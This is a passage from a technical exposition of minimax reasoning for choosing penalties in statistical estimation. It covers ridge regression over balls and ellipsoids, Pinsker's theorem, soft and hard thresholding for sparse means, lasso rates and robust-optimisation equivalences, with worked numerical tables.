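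However, this simulation set B to the true length of b. The true b was therefore the worst case, and the minimax strength was also the best strength for it. Cross-validation had to estimate that strength from the data.

The other two designs are harder. Each has 500 observations, with dependence between neighbouring ones. One has 50 correlated covariates and the other has 300. The coefficients come from a random scheme that makes about a fifth of them zero. The economists rescaled them so that the covariates explained 5, 20 or 50 per cent of the variance in the outcome, and set B to the 90th percentile of ‖b‖ in 2,000 draws from the same scheme. With 50 covariates, cross-validation was slightly worse than the minimax choice at 5 and 20 per cent and slightly better at 50 per cent. With 300 covariates, cross-validation had a slightly lower average excess risk. The approximation was also less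 accurate there, as expected, because the theory holds the number of covariates fixed while the sample grows.

Both methods had a lower excess risk than least squares in these designs, especially when the covariates explained little. But B still came from the process that generated the coefficients, so none of the three designs shows how the minimax choice performs when the bound is badly chosen.

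### How much a better estimator could gain

On the ten-schools class with a limit of 10, the best quadratic penalty has a worst-case risk at most about 11 per cent above the minimax risk. This gap shrinks towards zero as the number of coefficients grows. Dicker (2016), in *Ridge regression and asymptotic minimax estimation over spheres of growing dimension*, proved this for a regression with n observations, d independent standard Gaussian predictors and independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. The class is the sphere of coefficient vectors β with ‖β‖ = R, and the risk is an average over the predictors as well as the noise.

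Because rotation leaves this problem unchanged, the uniform distribution over the sphere is a least favourable prior, and its posterior mean is minimax. That estimator is hard to compute, but ridge regression with strength d/R² is the posterior mean under a more convenient prior, in which the coefficients are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance R²/d. Under this prior, ‖β‖² has mean R² and a standard deviation that is 45 per cent of R² for ten coefficients and 4.5 per cent for a thousand. As d grows, the Gaussian prior concentrates near the sphere, and the two estimators have nearly the same risk.

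Dicker also bounds the difference for finite samples. When n is much larger than d, the bound is about 1/d of ridge regression's risk. The result extends to the whole ball because the minimax risk over the ball is at least as large as over its surface, and ridge regression's worst case on the ball occurs at the surface.

When d and n grow in proportion, the risk approaches a limit that depends on their ratio. For R² = 1, where the predictors explain half the variance in the outcome, Dicker's formula gives:

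| Coefficients per observation, d/n | Limiting risk of ridge regression |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.95 |

Setting every coefficient to zero has a risk of 1. With two observations per coefficient, least squares has the same risk in the limit. With ten coefficients per observation, ridge regression is only slightly better than setting every coefficient to zero, and by Dicker's theorem no other estimator does appreciably better than ridge over the sphere. This small advantage disappears as d/n grows without limit.

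The theorem's conditions are demanding. If the predictors are correlated, the statistician must know their covariance matrix or estimate it very accurately, and Dicker notes that such accurate estimation may be impossible when d is comparable to n. The statistician must also know the noise variance or estimate it well. The argument also relies on the predictors and errors being Gaussian, which makes the problem symmetric under rotation.

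A sphere includes vectors with only a few non-zero coefficients but doesn't distinguish them from the rest. If the statistician knows that most coefficients are zero, another estimator might use that fact. Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Signal-to-noise ratio aware minimax analysis of sparse linear regression*, studied the class in which at most k of d coefficients are non-zero and ‖β‖² is at most R². They let k/d shrink to zero and varied the size of the non-zero coefficients relative to the noise.

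When the non-zero coefficients are weak, the minimax risk is approximately R²(1 − R²/(dσ²)), and ridge regression with strength dσ²/R² attains it to this accuracy. Knowing that the vector is sparse then helps little, because the non-zero coefficients are too weak to locate. But ridge regression is only slightly better than setting every coefficient to zero. With ten non-zero coefficients out of a thousand, each half a noise standard deviation in size, it lowers the risk by a quarter of one per cent.

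When the non-zero coefficients are large compared with the noise, ridge regression is no longer optimal to this accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues found a better penalty that combines quadratic and absolute-value terms. Its gain over the zero estimate grows roughly exponentially with the squared signal-to-noise ratio, whereas the gain of the best ridge penalty grows only in proportion to it.

### Coefficients of different expected size

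A ball constrains every coefficient equally, but a statistician often expects some to be smaller than others. For instance, if a smooth curve is written as a sum of waves of increasing frequency, the high-frequency waves must be small. *Pinsker's Theorem for Sobolev ellipsoids* defines a class of smooth curves by limiting Σaⱼ²θⱼ², where θⱼ is the size of the jth wave. If the limit is on the curve's first derivative, aⱼ grows roughly like j.

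In general, an ellipsoid is the class of all sequences θ₁, θ₂, … with

Σaⱼ²θⱼ² ≤ M.

A large aⱼ means that the class confines θⱼ to a narrow range. If the aⱼ increase without limit, there can be infinitely many coefficients, each measured with noise variance σ². A single penalty strength would then be useless, because it would give every measurement the same weight and the variances would add up to infinity.

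Suppose instead that the estimator multiplies measurement j by its own weight wⱼ. Its risk is the sum of wⱼ²σ² + (1 − wⱼ)²θⱼ² over all j. Nature has a budget of M and pays aⱼ² for each unit of θⱼ². The most damaging use of the budget is to spend it all on the coordinate where (1 − wⱼ)/aⱼ is largest. If that largest value is η, the worst-case risk is

σ²Σwⱼ² + Mη².

For a given η, every weight must be at least 1 − ηaⱼ. Smaller weights have less variance, so the best choice is the smallest weight allowed:

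wⱼ = (1 − ηaⱼ)₊,

where the plus sign means that negative values become zero. These are called the Pinsker weights, after Mark Pinsker, who solved the problem in 1980. It remains to choose η, and setting the derivative of the worst-case risk with respect to η to zero gives

σ²Σaⱼ(1 − ηaⱼ)₊ = ηM.

Substituting this into the worst-case risk reduces it to σ²Σwⱼ.

Let aⱼ = j, σ² = 1 and M = 10. Then η = ¼ solves the equation, because the left-hand side is ¾ + 1 + ¾ = 2.5 and so is the right. The weights are ¾, ½, ¼ and then zero, and the worst-case risk is their sum, 1.5. A quadratic penalty λⱼtⱼ² on the estimate tⱼ gives a weight of 1/(1 + λⱼ), so each weight corresponds to a strength:

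| Coordinate j | Largest θⱼ² in the class | Weight | Penalty strength | θⱼ² at the hardest truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | ¾ | 1/3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.5 | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.11 | ¼ | 3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0 | infinite | 0 |

The estimator ignores the fourth and all later measurements, although θ₄ could be as large as 0.79. Using the whole budget on any one of the first four coordinates adds the same 0.625 to the risk, and using it on a later coordinate adds less.

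*Linear minimax risk over general ellipsoids* uses the last column in its proof that no other choice of weights has a lower worst case. The values in that column use the whole budget, since 1 × 3 + 4 × 1 + 9 × 1/3 = 10. Even someone who knew these θⱼ² and chose the best weight for each coordinate would have a risk of 1.5, because the best weights for these values are the Pinsker weights.

A more obvious penalty for this class is λΣj²tⱼ², which penalises the quantity that the class limits. Its weights, 1/(1 + λj²), never reach zero. At its best strength, about 0.32, its worst-case risk is 1.68, or 12 per cent above the minimum. Its worst-case truth lies entirely on the second coordinate, so some of the variance it incurs to reduce bias on the other coordinates does not lower its worst-case risk.

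The number of coordinates worth keeping depends on the noise. If the noise variance falls from 1 to 0.5, η becomes 1/5, the weights become 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the worst-case risk falls to 1. The formula for the ball is the special case where aⱼ = 1 for the first d coordinates and all other coordinates are zero. Every weight is then R²/(dσ² + R²), which corresponds to a strength of dσ²/R².

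### Pinsker's theorem

The Pinsker weights give the smallest worst-case risk over an ellipsoid of any linear estimator. Pinsker also proved that, as the noise shrinks, the ratio of this risk to the minimax risk over all estimators tends to 1. A statistician who knows the ellipsoid and has precise enough data can therefore use a quadratic penalty with almost no increase in worst-case risk.

The proof uses a Gaussian prior in which θⱼ has mean 0 and variance equal to the hardest truth's θⱼ². The best estimator under this prior is linear with the Pinsker weights, and its Bayes risk is σ²Σwⱼ. As with the ten schools, the Gaussian prior puts some probability outside the class, so the argument from averages doesn't apply directly. In the worked case, Σj²θⱼ² averages 10 under this prior, with a standard deviation of 8.2.

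Less noise helps because more coordinates then matter and their random variations tend to cancel. With a noise variance of 0.001, the estimator keeps 39 coordinates, and the standard deviation of Σj²θⱼ² falls to about 2.5. As the noise vanishes, reducing the prior variances slightly puts almost all of the prior inside the ellipsoid, and the disadvantage of reducing them vanishes too.

The theorem gives the leading constant of the minimax risk as well as its rate. For the class with aⱼ = j, the risk is close to (3M/4)^(1/3) σ^(4/3) when the noise is small. Cai calls Pinsker's result the first exact evaluation of the asymptotic minimax risk in function estimation.

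*Metric Entropy and Minimax Risk of Ellipsoids* (Allard, 2025) gives an explicit upper bound on the relative gap between the linear and the overall minimax risk at every noise level. The estimator drops any coordinate whose largest possible |θⱼ| is below a cutoff ε, and the bound is proportional to σ/ε, apart from a slowly varying logarithmic factor. In the worked case ε is 0.79, and the bound is uninformative because it is far above 100 per cent. It is still above 100 per cent at a noise variance of 0.001.

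The earlier factor of 1.25 is more useful for moderate noise because it holds at every noise level. It implies that no estimator in the worked case has a worst-case risk below 1.2, compared with 1.5 for the Pinsker weights. Juditsky and Nemirovski (2016), in *Near-Optimality of Linear Recovery in Gaussian Observation Scheme under ‖·‖₂²-Loss*, give the factor as about 1.11 because they measure risk by the square root of the expected squared error.

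Juditsky and Nemirovski also consider problems in which the statistician observes the unknowns only indirectly, as in a blurred image, and the class is the region where several ellipsoids overlap. The axes of the ellipsoids and the directions of the blur may not line up, so the problem no longer splits into separate coordinates and there is no simple formula for the weights. They use convex optimisation to find a good linear estimator. They prove that its worst-case error is at most the minimax error times a factor that grows like the square root of a logarithm as the number of ellipsoids rises or the minimax error falls. They don't know whether this factor can be much reduced, even for a single ellipsoid.

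## Choosing the penalty's shape when few coefficients matter

Balls and ellipsoids limit how large the unknowns can be. Sometimes the statistician knows instead that only a few of the unknowns are nonzero, and these could be anywhere in the list and of any size. Quadratic penalties are useless over this class of problems.

Suppose there are a thousand schools instead of ten, each with one measurement of noise variance 1, and the tutoring programme has an effect in at most ten of them. There are then n = 1000 measurements and the same number of unknowns. The vector of effects has at most k = 10 non-zero entries, which makes it k-sparse. Any one effect can be arbitrarily large, so every positive quadratic strength still has an infinite worst-case risk. Giving each school its own strength doesn't help, because the large effect could be in any of them. The only linear rule with a finite worst-case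 risk is to apply no penalty, and its risk is 1000.

### A penalty that pulls equally hard everywhere

The quadratic penalty fails because its pull grows with the estimate, so the largest effects suffer the most bias. The absolute-value penalty pulls on every non-zero estimate with the same force. This leads to soft thresholding. To derive it, take one measurement x and choose the u that minimises

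(x − u)² + 2t|u|,

which is an absolute-value penalty of strength 2t. Suppose x is positive. For positive u, the derivative is 2(u − x + t), which is zero at u = x − t. If x is less than t, the derivative is positive for every positive u, so moving away from zero only raises the total and the best u is 0. Negative measurements work the same way with the signs reversed. So the threshold is t, and the bias can never exceed t.

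If the true effect is very large, the measurement almost certainly clears the threshold. The estimate is then x − t, which has variance 1 and bias −t, so the risk is 1 + t². If the true effect is zero, the estimate is also zero unless the noise exceeds t in size, and the risk is

r(t, 0) = 2[(1 + t²)Φ(−t) − tφ(t)],

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(−t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −t. The risk rises steadily with the size of the effect between these extremes. The worst k-sparse vector therefore has k enormous entries, and the worst-case risk is

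k(1 + t²) + (n − k)r(t, 0).

A higher threshold increases the first term, which comes from shrinking real effects, and reduces the second, which comes from noise that exceeds the threshold.

### A thousand means

Two thresholds are common in the theory. One is √(2 log n), which is 3.72 here and doesn't require the statistician to know k. The other is √(2 log(n/k)), which is 3.03. The threshold that minimises the worst-case formula numerically is much lower than either, at about 1.95:

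| Threshold | Risk from 10 huge effects | Risk from 990 zeros | Worst-case risk | Zeros that pass the threshold, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 10 | 990 | 1000 | 990 |
| 1.95 | 48 | 13 | 61 | 51 |
| 3.03 | 102 | 0.4 | 102 | 2.4 |
| 3.72 | 148 | 0.02 | 148 | 0.2 |

All three positive thresholds do much better than no penalty. But the highest has more than twice the worst-case risk of the best, and nearly all of its risk comes from shrinking the ten real effects.

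Johnstone (1998), in *Oracle Inequalities and Nonparametric Function Estimation*, describes the threshold √(2 log n) as attractive because it is conservative. If every effect is zero, the probability that all the estimates are zero approaches 1 as n grows, and is about 82 per cent with a thousand means. He adds that smaller thresholds give a lower mean squared error, so the choice depends on what the estimates are for. Someone who will send inspectors to every school with a non-zero estimate would not want 51 false alarms, but those false alarms add little to the squared error because most exceed the threshold by very little.

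The argument for a threshold of √(2 log(n/k)) is asymptotic. *Signal-to-noise ratio aware minimaxity and higher-order asymptotics* (Guo, Weng and Maleki, 2022) gives the classical result that, as k/n shrinks to zero, the minimax risk divided by 2k log(n/k) tends to 1, and that soft thresholding at √(2 log(n/k)) achieves this limit. For ten effects among a thousand, 2k log(n/k) is about 92, but soft thresholding at 1.95 has a worst-case risk of 61, so the minimax risk is at most 61. The asymptotic value is therefore not a lower bound at this sample size. A statistician who took it for one would wrongly think that √(2 log(n/k)), which is 3.03 here and has a worst-case risk of 102, was nearly optimal.

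To see where the gap comes from, set the derivative of the worst-case risk to zero:

kt = 2(n − k)[φ(t) − tΦ(−t)].

When t is large, the bracket is close to φ(t)/t². Taking logarithms then gives t² ≈ 2 log(n/k) − 6 log t, apart from a constant. The theorem ignores the term 6 log t because it eventually becomes negligible compared with 2 log(n/k), but this happens extremely slowly. With one non-zero effect in a million, the best threshold is about 4.3 while the formula gives 5.3, and the formula's worst-case risk is still more than a third higher than the best. For a thousand means and different values of k, the comparison is:

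| k | Best threshold | Its worst-case risk | √(2 log(n/k)) | Its worst-case risk | 2k log(n/k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.63 | 9.5 | 3.72 | 14.8 | 13.8 |
| 10 | 1.95 | 61 | 3.03 | 102 | 92 |
| 100 | 1.14 | 329 | 2.15 | 567 | 461 |

Adding the next term of the expansion makes matters worse. Han (2026), in *Higher-Order Risk Comparisons of Oracle-Calibrated Global–Local Priors*, writes this term as −2√2·k√(L log L), where L = log(n/k). For ten effects in a thousand it is −75, which would leave a minimax risk of 17. Guo and colleagues write the same term in a form that is equivalent in the limit but equals −90 here, which would leave about 2. That is impossible, since even someone who knew which ten effects were non-zero, but not their sizes, would have a minimax risk of 10. It is much safer to minimise the exact worst-case formula, which takes a few lines of code. (The formula needs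 k, or at least an upper limit on it. Rules that control the false discovery rate, and a related penalty called SLOPE, are ways to manage without one.)

### How large are the non-zero effects?

Hard thresholding, which leaves a measurement alone if it exceeds the threshold and otherwise sets it to zero, also reaches 2k log(n/k) in the limit. It corresponds to a penalty of t² on every non-zero estimate, whatever its size. Guo and colleagues proved that when the class allows large enough effects, hard thresholding also matches the second term of the expansion, while soft thresholding does not. With a thousand means and ten non-zero effects, though, soft thresholding does better. Its worst-case risk is 61, compared with 73 for hard thresholding at its best threshold of about 3.3.

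The worst case for hard thresholding isn't an enormous effect, which it estimates without bias. It is an effect of about 3.1, close enough to the threshold that the rule often sets it to zero. The next table gives the risk when the ten non-zero effects all have the same size. The quadratic penalty has an advantage here, since its strength is the best one for each size, while the two thresholds stay fixed:

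| Size of the ten effects | Best quadratic penalty | Soft threshold of 1.95 | Hard threshold of 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 22 | 23 |
| 2 | 38 | 42 | 52 |
| 3 | 83 | 56 | 73 |
| 4 | 138 | 61 | 56 |
| 10 | 500 | 61 | 22 |

Guo and colleagues found the same order in a simulation in which about n^(2/3) of the n means were 1.5 and the rest were zero. With all three rules tuned as well as possible, hard thresholding had the lowest error when the noise was small. Soft thresholding overtook it as the noise grew, and the linear rule beat both when the noise grew further.

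They concluded that a sparse class should also limit the size of the effects relative to the noise. They recommended a quadratic penalty for weak effects and a combination of quadratic and absolute-value terms for intermediate ones, as Ghosh and colleagues later did for regression. Knowing that most effects are zero therefore does not by itself justify the absolute-value penalty. The non-zero effects must also be large enough to stand out, which in this example means a little over two noise standard deviations.

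The leading term is also little help in choosing among Bayesian estimators. Han studied priors that shrink small effects heavily and large ones hardly at all, including the horseshoe and the heavier-tailed horseshoe+. Both can reach 2k log(n/k). Han found that with each prior at its best overall scale, the horseshoe has the smaller worst-case risk, but the difference is of order k/L², which is tiny compared with the leading term. Han treats first-order minimaxity as a way to screen out bad priors, not as a complete basis for choosing among the rest.

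### Nature's best sparse strategy

The lower bound behind 2k log(n/k) uses the argument from averages, with a prior chosen to make real effects hard to distinguish from the largest noise values. Johnstone describes one such prior, in which each mean is zero with probability 1 − δ and otherwise equals a single positive value close to √(2 log(1/δ)).

Suppose δ is 1 per cent and the non-zero value is 3.03. A measurement of 3.03 is a hundred times as probable if the effect is real as it is if the effect is zero, but zeros are 99 times as common, so the odds are about even. If the non-zero value is 2.5, a measurement of 2.5 leaves only a 19 per cent chance that the effect is real, and the best estimate is about 0.5. If it is 4, a measurement of 4 raises that chance to 97 per cent. The worst case is therefore an effect large enough to cause a large loss when the statistician misses it but not large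 enough to be obvious. In the limit, the statistician misses nearly all the effects just below √(2 log(n/k)) and loses about 2 log(n/k) on each.

On a ball, by contrast, the worst case spreads the signal over all the coordinates. The two worst cases are a useful check on the choice of penalty, because they describe the truths that each penalty guards against. Suppose two vectors of a thousand effects both have ‖θ‖² = 100, but one has a single effect of 10 and the other an effect of 0.32 in every school. The best quadratic penalty for this length has a risk of 91 in both cases. Soft thresholding at 1.95 has a risk of 18 for the single effect and 108 for the thousand small ones, which is worse than setting every estimate to zero. The absolute-value penalty therefore suits a programme that might transform a handful of schools, while the quadratic is better for one that might help every school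 slightly.

### Between sparse and dense

Few real vectors have entries that are exactly zero. A softer way to express sparsity is to limit

|θ₁|ᵖ + … + |θₙ|ᵖ

for some p between 0 and 2. The set of vectors that meet the limit is an ℓp ball (although for p < 1 it isn't convex). At p = 2 it is the ordinary ball. As p falls towards zero, the sum approaches a count of the non-zero entries, so the class increasingly favours vectors with a few large entries over vectors with many small ones.

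For example, let p = 1 and suppose that the absolute effects in the thousand schools add up to at most 20. The worst case for a quadratic penalty is a single effect of 20, which gives a risk of 286 at the best penalty strength. The worst case for soft thresholding with a threshold of 1.95 is eight effects of about 2.5, which gives a risk of 43.

When the unknown is a function, the disadvantage of linear estimators can grow without bound as the data increase. Donoho and Johnstone (1998), in *Minimax Estimation via Wavelet Shrinkage*, wrote the function as a sum of wavelets, which are short waves at different positions and scales. Limits on the function's roughness then become limits on the wavelet coefficients, with an index p that works much as it does for ℓp balls. Donoho and Johnstone proved that for p < 2, linear estimators can't match the minimax rate, but suitable thresholding of the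 coefficients comes within a constant factor of the minimax risk.

One example is the class of functions with bounded total variation, meaning that a function's rises and falls add up to no more than some limit. The minimax risk falls like n^(−2/3), but the lowest worst-case risk of any linear estimator falls only like n^(−1/2). With a thousand times as much data, the minimax risk falls by a factor of 100 and the linear risk by a factor of about 32.

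Such a function can be flat over most of its range and jump at a few unknown points. The amount of smoothing in a linear smoother has to be chosen without knowing where the jumps are. Heavy smoothing blurs the jumps, while light smoothing leaves noise in the flat parts. Thresholding keeps the fine-scale wavelets near a jump and discards the others, so in effect it smooths less near the jumps than elsewhere.

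Donoho and Johnstone also found that the least favourable priors for p < 2 have a few randomly scattered non-zero coefficients at fine scales. From informal experimentation, they report that the wavelet transforms of real spectra and digitised images often look like this. This resemblance is a better reason for choosing a class than mathematical convenience, and it can be checked on similar past data.

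### Sparse regression

In regression, the absolute-value penalty gives the lasso. The measured variables may be correlated, and there may be more coefficients (d) than observations (n), so the problem no longer separates into one soft-thresholding problem per coefficient.

Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2009), in *Minimax rates of estimation for high-dimensional linear regression over ℓq-balls*, found how fast the minimax risk falls when X is suitably well behaved. For k-sparse coefficient vectors, the rate is

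σ²k log(d/k)/n.

The factor k log(d/k) is roughly the logarithm of the number of ways to choose k variables out of d. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten variables from a thousand, but the logarithm of this number is only 54, so searching among so many possibilities costs surprisingly little data. If the class instead limits the sum of |βⱼ|^q to R, for some q above 0 and at most 1, the rate is

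R(σ² log d/n)^(1 − q/2).

Raskutti and colleagues explain this rate by imagining a statistician who estimates only the largest coefficients, roughly those above √(log d/n) when σ = 1. As more data arrive, more coefficients become worth estimating, so the risk falls more slowly than under exact sparsity. At q = 1, halving the risk takes four times as much data instead of twice as much.

These results hold only up to constant factors, and the constants in the upper bounds are large (up to 144, before factors that depend on X). The upper bounds come from least squares restricted to the class, not from the lasso. For k-sparse vectors, that means comparing every possible choice of k variables, which is infeasible with 10²³ choices, whereas the lasso is a convex problem that a computer can solve quickly.

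The lasso also achieves the rate for sparse vectors, up to constants and with log d in place of log(d/k), but the known proofs require more of X. For both methods, the proofs must rule out different coefficient vectors that give nearly the same predictions. For the exhaustive search, it is enough that Xθ is never small compared with θ when θ has at most 2k non-zero entries, because the difference between two k-sparse vectors always has this form. The lasso's errors can be spread over many coefficients, so its usual requirement, the restricted eigenvalue condition, covers every θ in which the absolute values of the smaller entries add up to at most a fixed multiple of the sum of the k largest. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) calls this condition the more critical of the two assumptions behind the lasso's fast rate, the other being exact sparsity.

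Raskutti and colleagues give a small example with two observations, three variables and no noise:

| | Variable 1 | Variable 2 | Variable 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation 1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Observation 2 | 2 | −3 | −3 |

If the true coefficients are (1, 0, 0), the outcomes are 1 and 2. The coefficients (0, −1/3, −1/3) give exactly the same outcomes, but their absolute values add up to 2/3 instead of 1, so they have a smaller lasso penalty than the true coefficients. A search for a single variable that fits the data would find the right answer. Here, rescaling the columns to equal length before applying the penalty solves the problem. With equal column lengths and no noise, no other exact fit can have a smaller penalty than a true vector with one non-zero coefficient. With two or more non-zero coefficients, rescaling does not guarantee this.

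The conditions matter much less for predicting outcomes than for estimating coefficients. If two columns of X are identical, no method can determine which of them has the effect, so the worst-case error in the coefficients is infinite, but the predictions are the same whichever column has it. Raskutti and colleagues proved that exhaustive search achieves the rate for prediction with any X, although this doesn't carry over to the lasso.

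### The lasso's exact worst case with random predictors

One kind of design has a precise answer, including the constants. In *The Noise-Sensitivity Phase Transition in Compressed Sensing*, Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2010) let the entries of X be independent Gaussian variables with variance 1/n, so each column has length close to 1. They let n, d and k grow in proportion, with fewer observations than coefficients.

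In this limit the lasso behaves like soft thresholding of separate measurements, but with extra noise, because errors in the other coefficients interfere with each one. Let the original noise variance be 1 and let m be the lasso's mean squared error per coefficient. The effective noise variance is then 1 + md/n. If M is the best worst-case risk of soft thresholding per coefficient at noise variance 1, the lasso's worst case satisfies

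m = M(1 + md/n), so m = M/(1 − Md/n).

When one coefficient in a hundred is non-zero, M is 0.061, the figure from the thousand schools. Multiplying m by a thousand coefficients gives these totals:

| Observations | Effective noise variance | Worst-case squared error of the best-tuned lasso |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.14 | 70 |
| 250 | 1.32 | 81 |
| 100 | 2.58 | 158 |
| 61 or fewer | no finite value | infinite |

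With a quarter as many observations as coefficients, the worst-case error is only a third higher than the error of 61 for separate measurements. Each column keeps the same length, so having fewer observations adds interference without making any single measurement noisier. As the number of observations falls further, the error rises steeply and becomes infinite at about 61 observations. Donoho and colleagues showed that this is also the boundary beyond which the lasso fails to recover sparse vectors even without noise.

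Their derivation was partly heuristic and supported by simulations, but a proof for Gaussian designs soon followed. Donoho, Johnstone and colleagues (2011), in *Compressed Sensing over ℓp-balls*, built on it to find the lasso's exact worst case over ℓp balls with p at most 1. The hardest vectors again have a few non-zero entries of equal size. If the absolute coefficients add up to at most C, there is no noise, and there are far fewer observations than coefficients, the worst-case squared error is close to 2C² log(d/n)/n. All these figures are for the lasso at its best penalty strength, so they don't rule out a lower worst case for another estimator.

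Predictors in real data are seldom independent, and correlation between them changes how strong the lasso penalty needs to be. The penalty has to outweigh the largest chance correlation between the noise and any predictor. *Prediction Suboptimality of the Lasso in Sparse Linear Regression* (2026) estimates the average size of this largest correlation for two designs, each with 250 observations and 500 predictors. It is 0.203 for independent predictors and 0.155 for predictors in 25 tight clusters. The general upper bound for 500 predictors is 0.235, so for the clustered design, a penalty based on the bound would be about 50% stronger than one based on the estimate.

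## Penalties as protection against errors in the data

So far the worst case has ranged over possible truths, but robust optimisation, a branch of operations research, takes it over possible data sets. The statistician specifies an uncertainty set, which contains every data set that slightly different measurements might have produced, and chooses the coefficients whose largest misfit over that set is smallest. For many uncertainty sets, this gives the same coefficients as minimising the misfit plus a familiar penalty.

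A minimax penalty limits the expected distance between the estimate and the truth, for every truth in the class. A robust fit instead limits the misfit on every data set in the uncertainty set, and this does not by itself limit the estimate's distance from the truth. For example, setting every coefficient to zero gives complete protection against errors in the measured variables, because the predictions then don't depend on those variables, but the estimate may be far from the truth.

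### One data point

Suppose a data point has inputs x = (2, 1) and outcome y = 5, and the coefficients are β = (1, 2). The prediction is 4, so the residual r is 1. Suppose also that an error Δ, whose size in some norm is at most δ, changes the inputs to x + Δ. The residual becomes r − Δ·β, where Δ·β is the sum of each input's error times its coefficient.

The dual norm of β, written ‖β‖*, is the largest value of Δ·β over all errors of size at most 1. For errors of size at most δ, Δ·β can therefore take any value from −δ‖β‖* to δ‖β‖*. The worst error pushes the residual further from zero, so the worst squared residual is

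(|r| + δ‖β‖*)².

The coefficients enter because they multiply the errors in the inputs. Different limits on the error lead to different dual norms:

| Limit on the error (δ = 0.1) | Dual norm of β | Worst inputs | Worst squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each input moves by at most 0.1 | Sum of absolute coefficients, 3 | (1.9, 0.9) | 1.69 |
| The error has length at most 0.1 | Length of β, 2.24 | (1.96, 0.91) | 1.50 |
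| The movements add up to at most 0.1 | Largest absolute coefficient, 2 | (2, 0.9) | 1.44 |

With n data points, each with its own error of size up to δ, the worst mean squared residual is

mean of r² + 2δ‖β‖* × mean of |r| + δ²‖β‖*².

Machine-learning researchers call minimising this quantity adversarial training. It resembles a penalised fit, but the multiplier of ‖β‖* depends on how well the coefficients fit the data.

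Because of this dependence, a robust fit may not shrink a coefficient at all. Take a single data point with input x = 2 and outcome y = 4. A quadratic penalty of strength 1 shrinks the coefficient from 2 to 1.6. The robust fit minimises |4 − 2β| + δ|β|, which leaves the coefficient at exactly 2 for any δ below 2. Reducing β from 2 to 1.9 would lower the most that input errors can add to the residual by only 0.1δ, but would create a residual of 0.2. Once δ exceeds 2, the error could cancel the input entirely, and the best coefficient is zero.

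### Errors in a whole table of data

Let the measured variables form a matrix X with one row per observation, and let Δ be a matrix of errors of the same shape. Suppose the statistician limits only the overall length of Δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, to λ. Write r for the vector of residuals y − Xβ. By the triangle inequality, the length of the altered residual vector is at most

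‖r‖ + λ‖β‖.

An error matrix reaches this bound if it moves each row in proportion to that row's residual, in the direction that enlarges the residual. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) lists El Ghaoui and Lebret's 1997 paper on least squares with uncertain data among the first equivalence results of this kind.

Unlike in ridge regression, neither term is squared, but setting the derivative to zero shows that the solution is still a ridge estimate. Its strength is λ‖r‖/‖β‖, where r is the vector of residuals and β the vector of coefficients at the solution, assuming neither is zero. If the residuals have length 10, the coefficients have length 2 and λ is 1, the ridge strength is 5. The minimax strength over a ball, dσ²/R², depends on the noise in the outcomes and the greatest length allowed for the true coefficients. Here the user supplies λ, the size of the errors in X, and the fit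 to the data determines ‖r‖/‖β‖.

The lasso comes from limiting the errors in each variable separately. *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008), by Huan Xu, Constantine Caramanis and Shie Mannor, considers errors in which each column of Δ has length at most c. For instance, if a hundred people each report their height with an error of up to 1 cm, the errors in the height column have length at most 10 cm. When every column is limited to length c, the largest possible length of the residual vector is ‖r‖ + c‖β‖₁, where ‖β‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients.

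According to the review *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010), Xu and co-authors also used this equivalence to explain why the lasso sets coefficients to zero. The fit drops variable j if |xⱼ·r|/‖r‖ is at most c, where xⱼ is the variable's column of data and r is the vector of residuals. If the variables and residuals have mean zero, this ratio is the length of the smallest change to the column that would make it uncorrelated with the residuals. So the lasso drops a variable when an allowed measurement error could account for all of its remaining correlation with the outcome.

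A similar result holds for support vector machines, which classify points by the sign of a linear score. With classes labelled 1 and −1, the hinge loss of a point is 1 minus its label times its score, or zero if that is negative. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that the usual penalised classifier also solves a robust problem. In the version in *Gaussian Robust Classification*, the sizes of the errors in all the points add up to at most λ. Moving a point by a distance t raises its hinge loss by at most t times the dual norm of the coefficients, so the total loss rises by at most λ times that norm. It can rise by that much if all the error is in one point that already has a positive loss.

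Xu and colleagues used the equivalence to give a new proof that support vector machines are consistent, and concluded that these machines generalise well because they are robust. But the uncertainty set is rather unlike ordinary measurement error. With a thousand points and λ = 1, the set allows one point to move by 1 or every point to move by 0.001, but not every point to move by 0.01.

### When protection is not a penalty

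Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, worked out when these equivalences hold. A natural uncertainty set for which they fail allows every entry of X to be wrong by up to λ. Each residual can then grow by λ‖β‖₁, and the worst length of the residual vector is the square root of the sum of (|rᵢ| + λ‖β‖₁)². Suppose λ‖β‖₁ is 1 and there are four observations:

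| Residuals | Length before errors | Worst length | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 3.46 | 1.46 |
| 100, 0, 0, 0 | 100 | 101.01 | 1.01 |

A penalty would have to add the same amount in every row, because the coefficients have the same size. The increase is always between λ‖β‖₁ and √n times that amount, where n is the number of observations. With 10,000 observations the upper limit is a hundred times the lower one, so knowing the size of the errors does little to determine the equivalent penalty strength. Bertsimas and Copenhaver showed that when the equivalence fails, the robust solution may not solve the penalised problem at any strength.

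The equivalence is restored if the misfit is the sum of the absolute residuals, because the same errors then add nλ‖β‖₁ whatever the residuals are. Bertsimas and Copenhaver also proved that, for any misfit measured by a norm and any penalty that is a norm, there is an uncertainty set that makes the robust and penalised problems equivalent. The set contains every error matrix that changes the predictions, in the misfit norm, by at most λ times the penalty norm of the coefficients.

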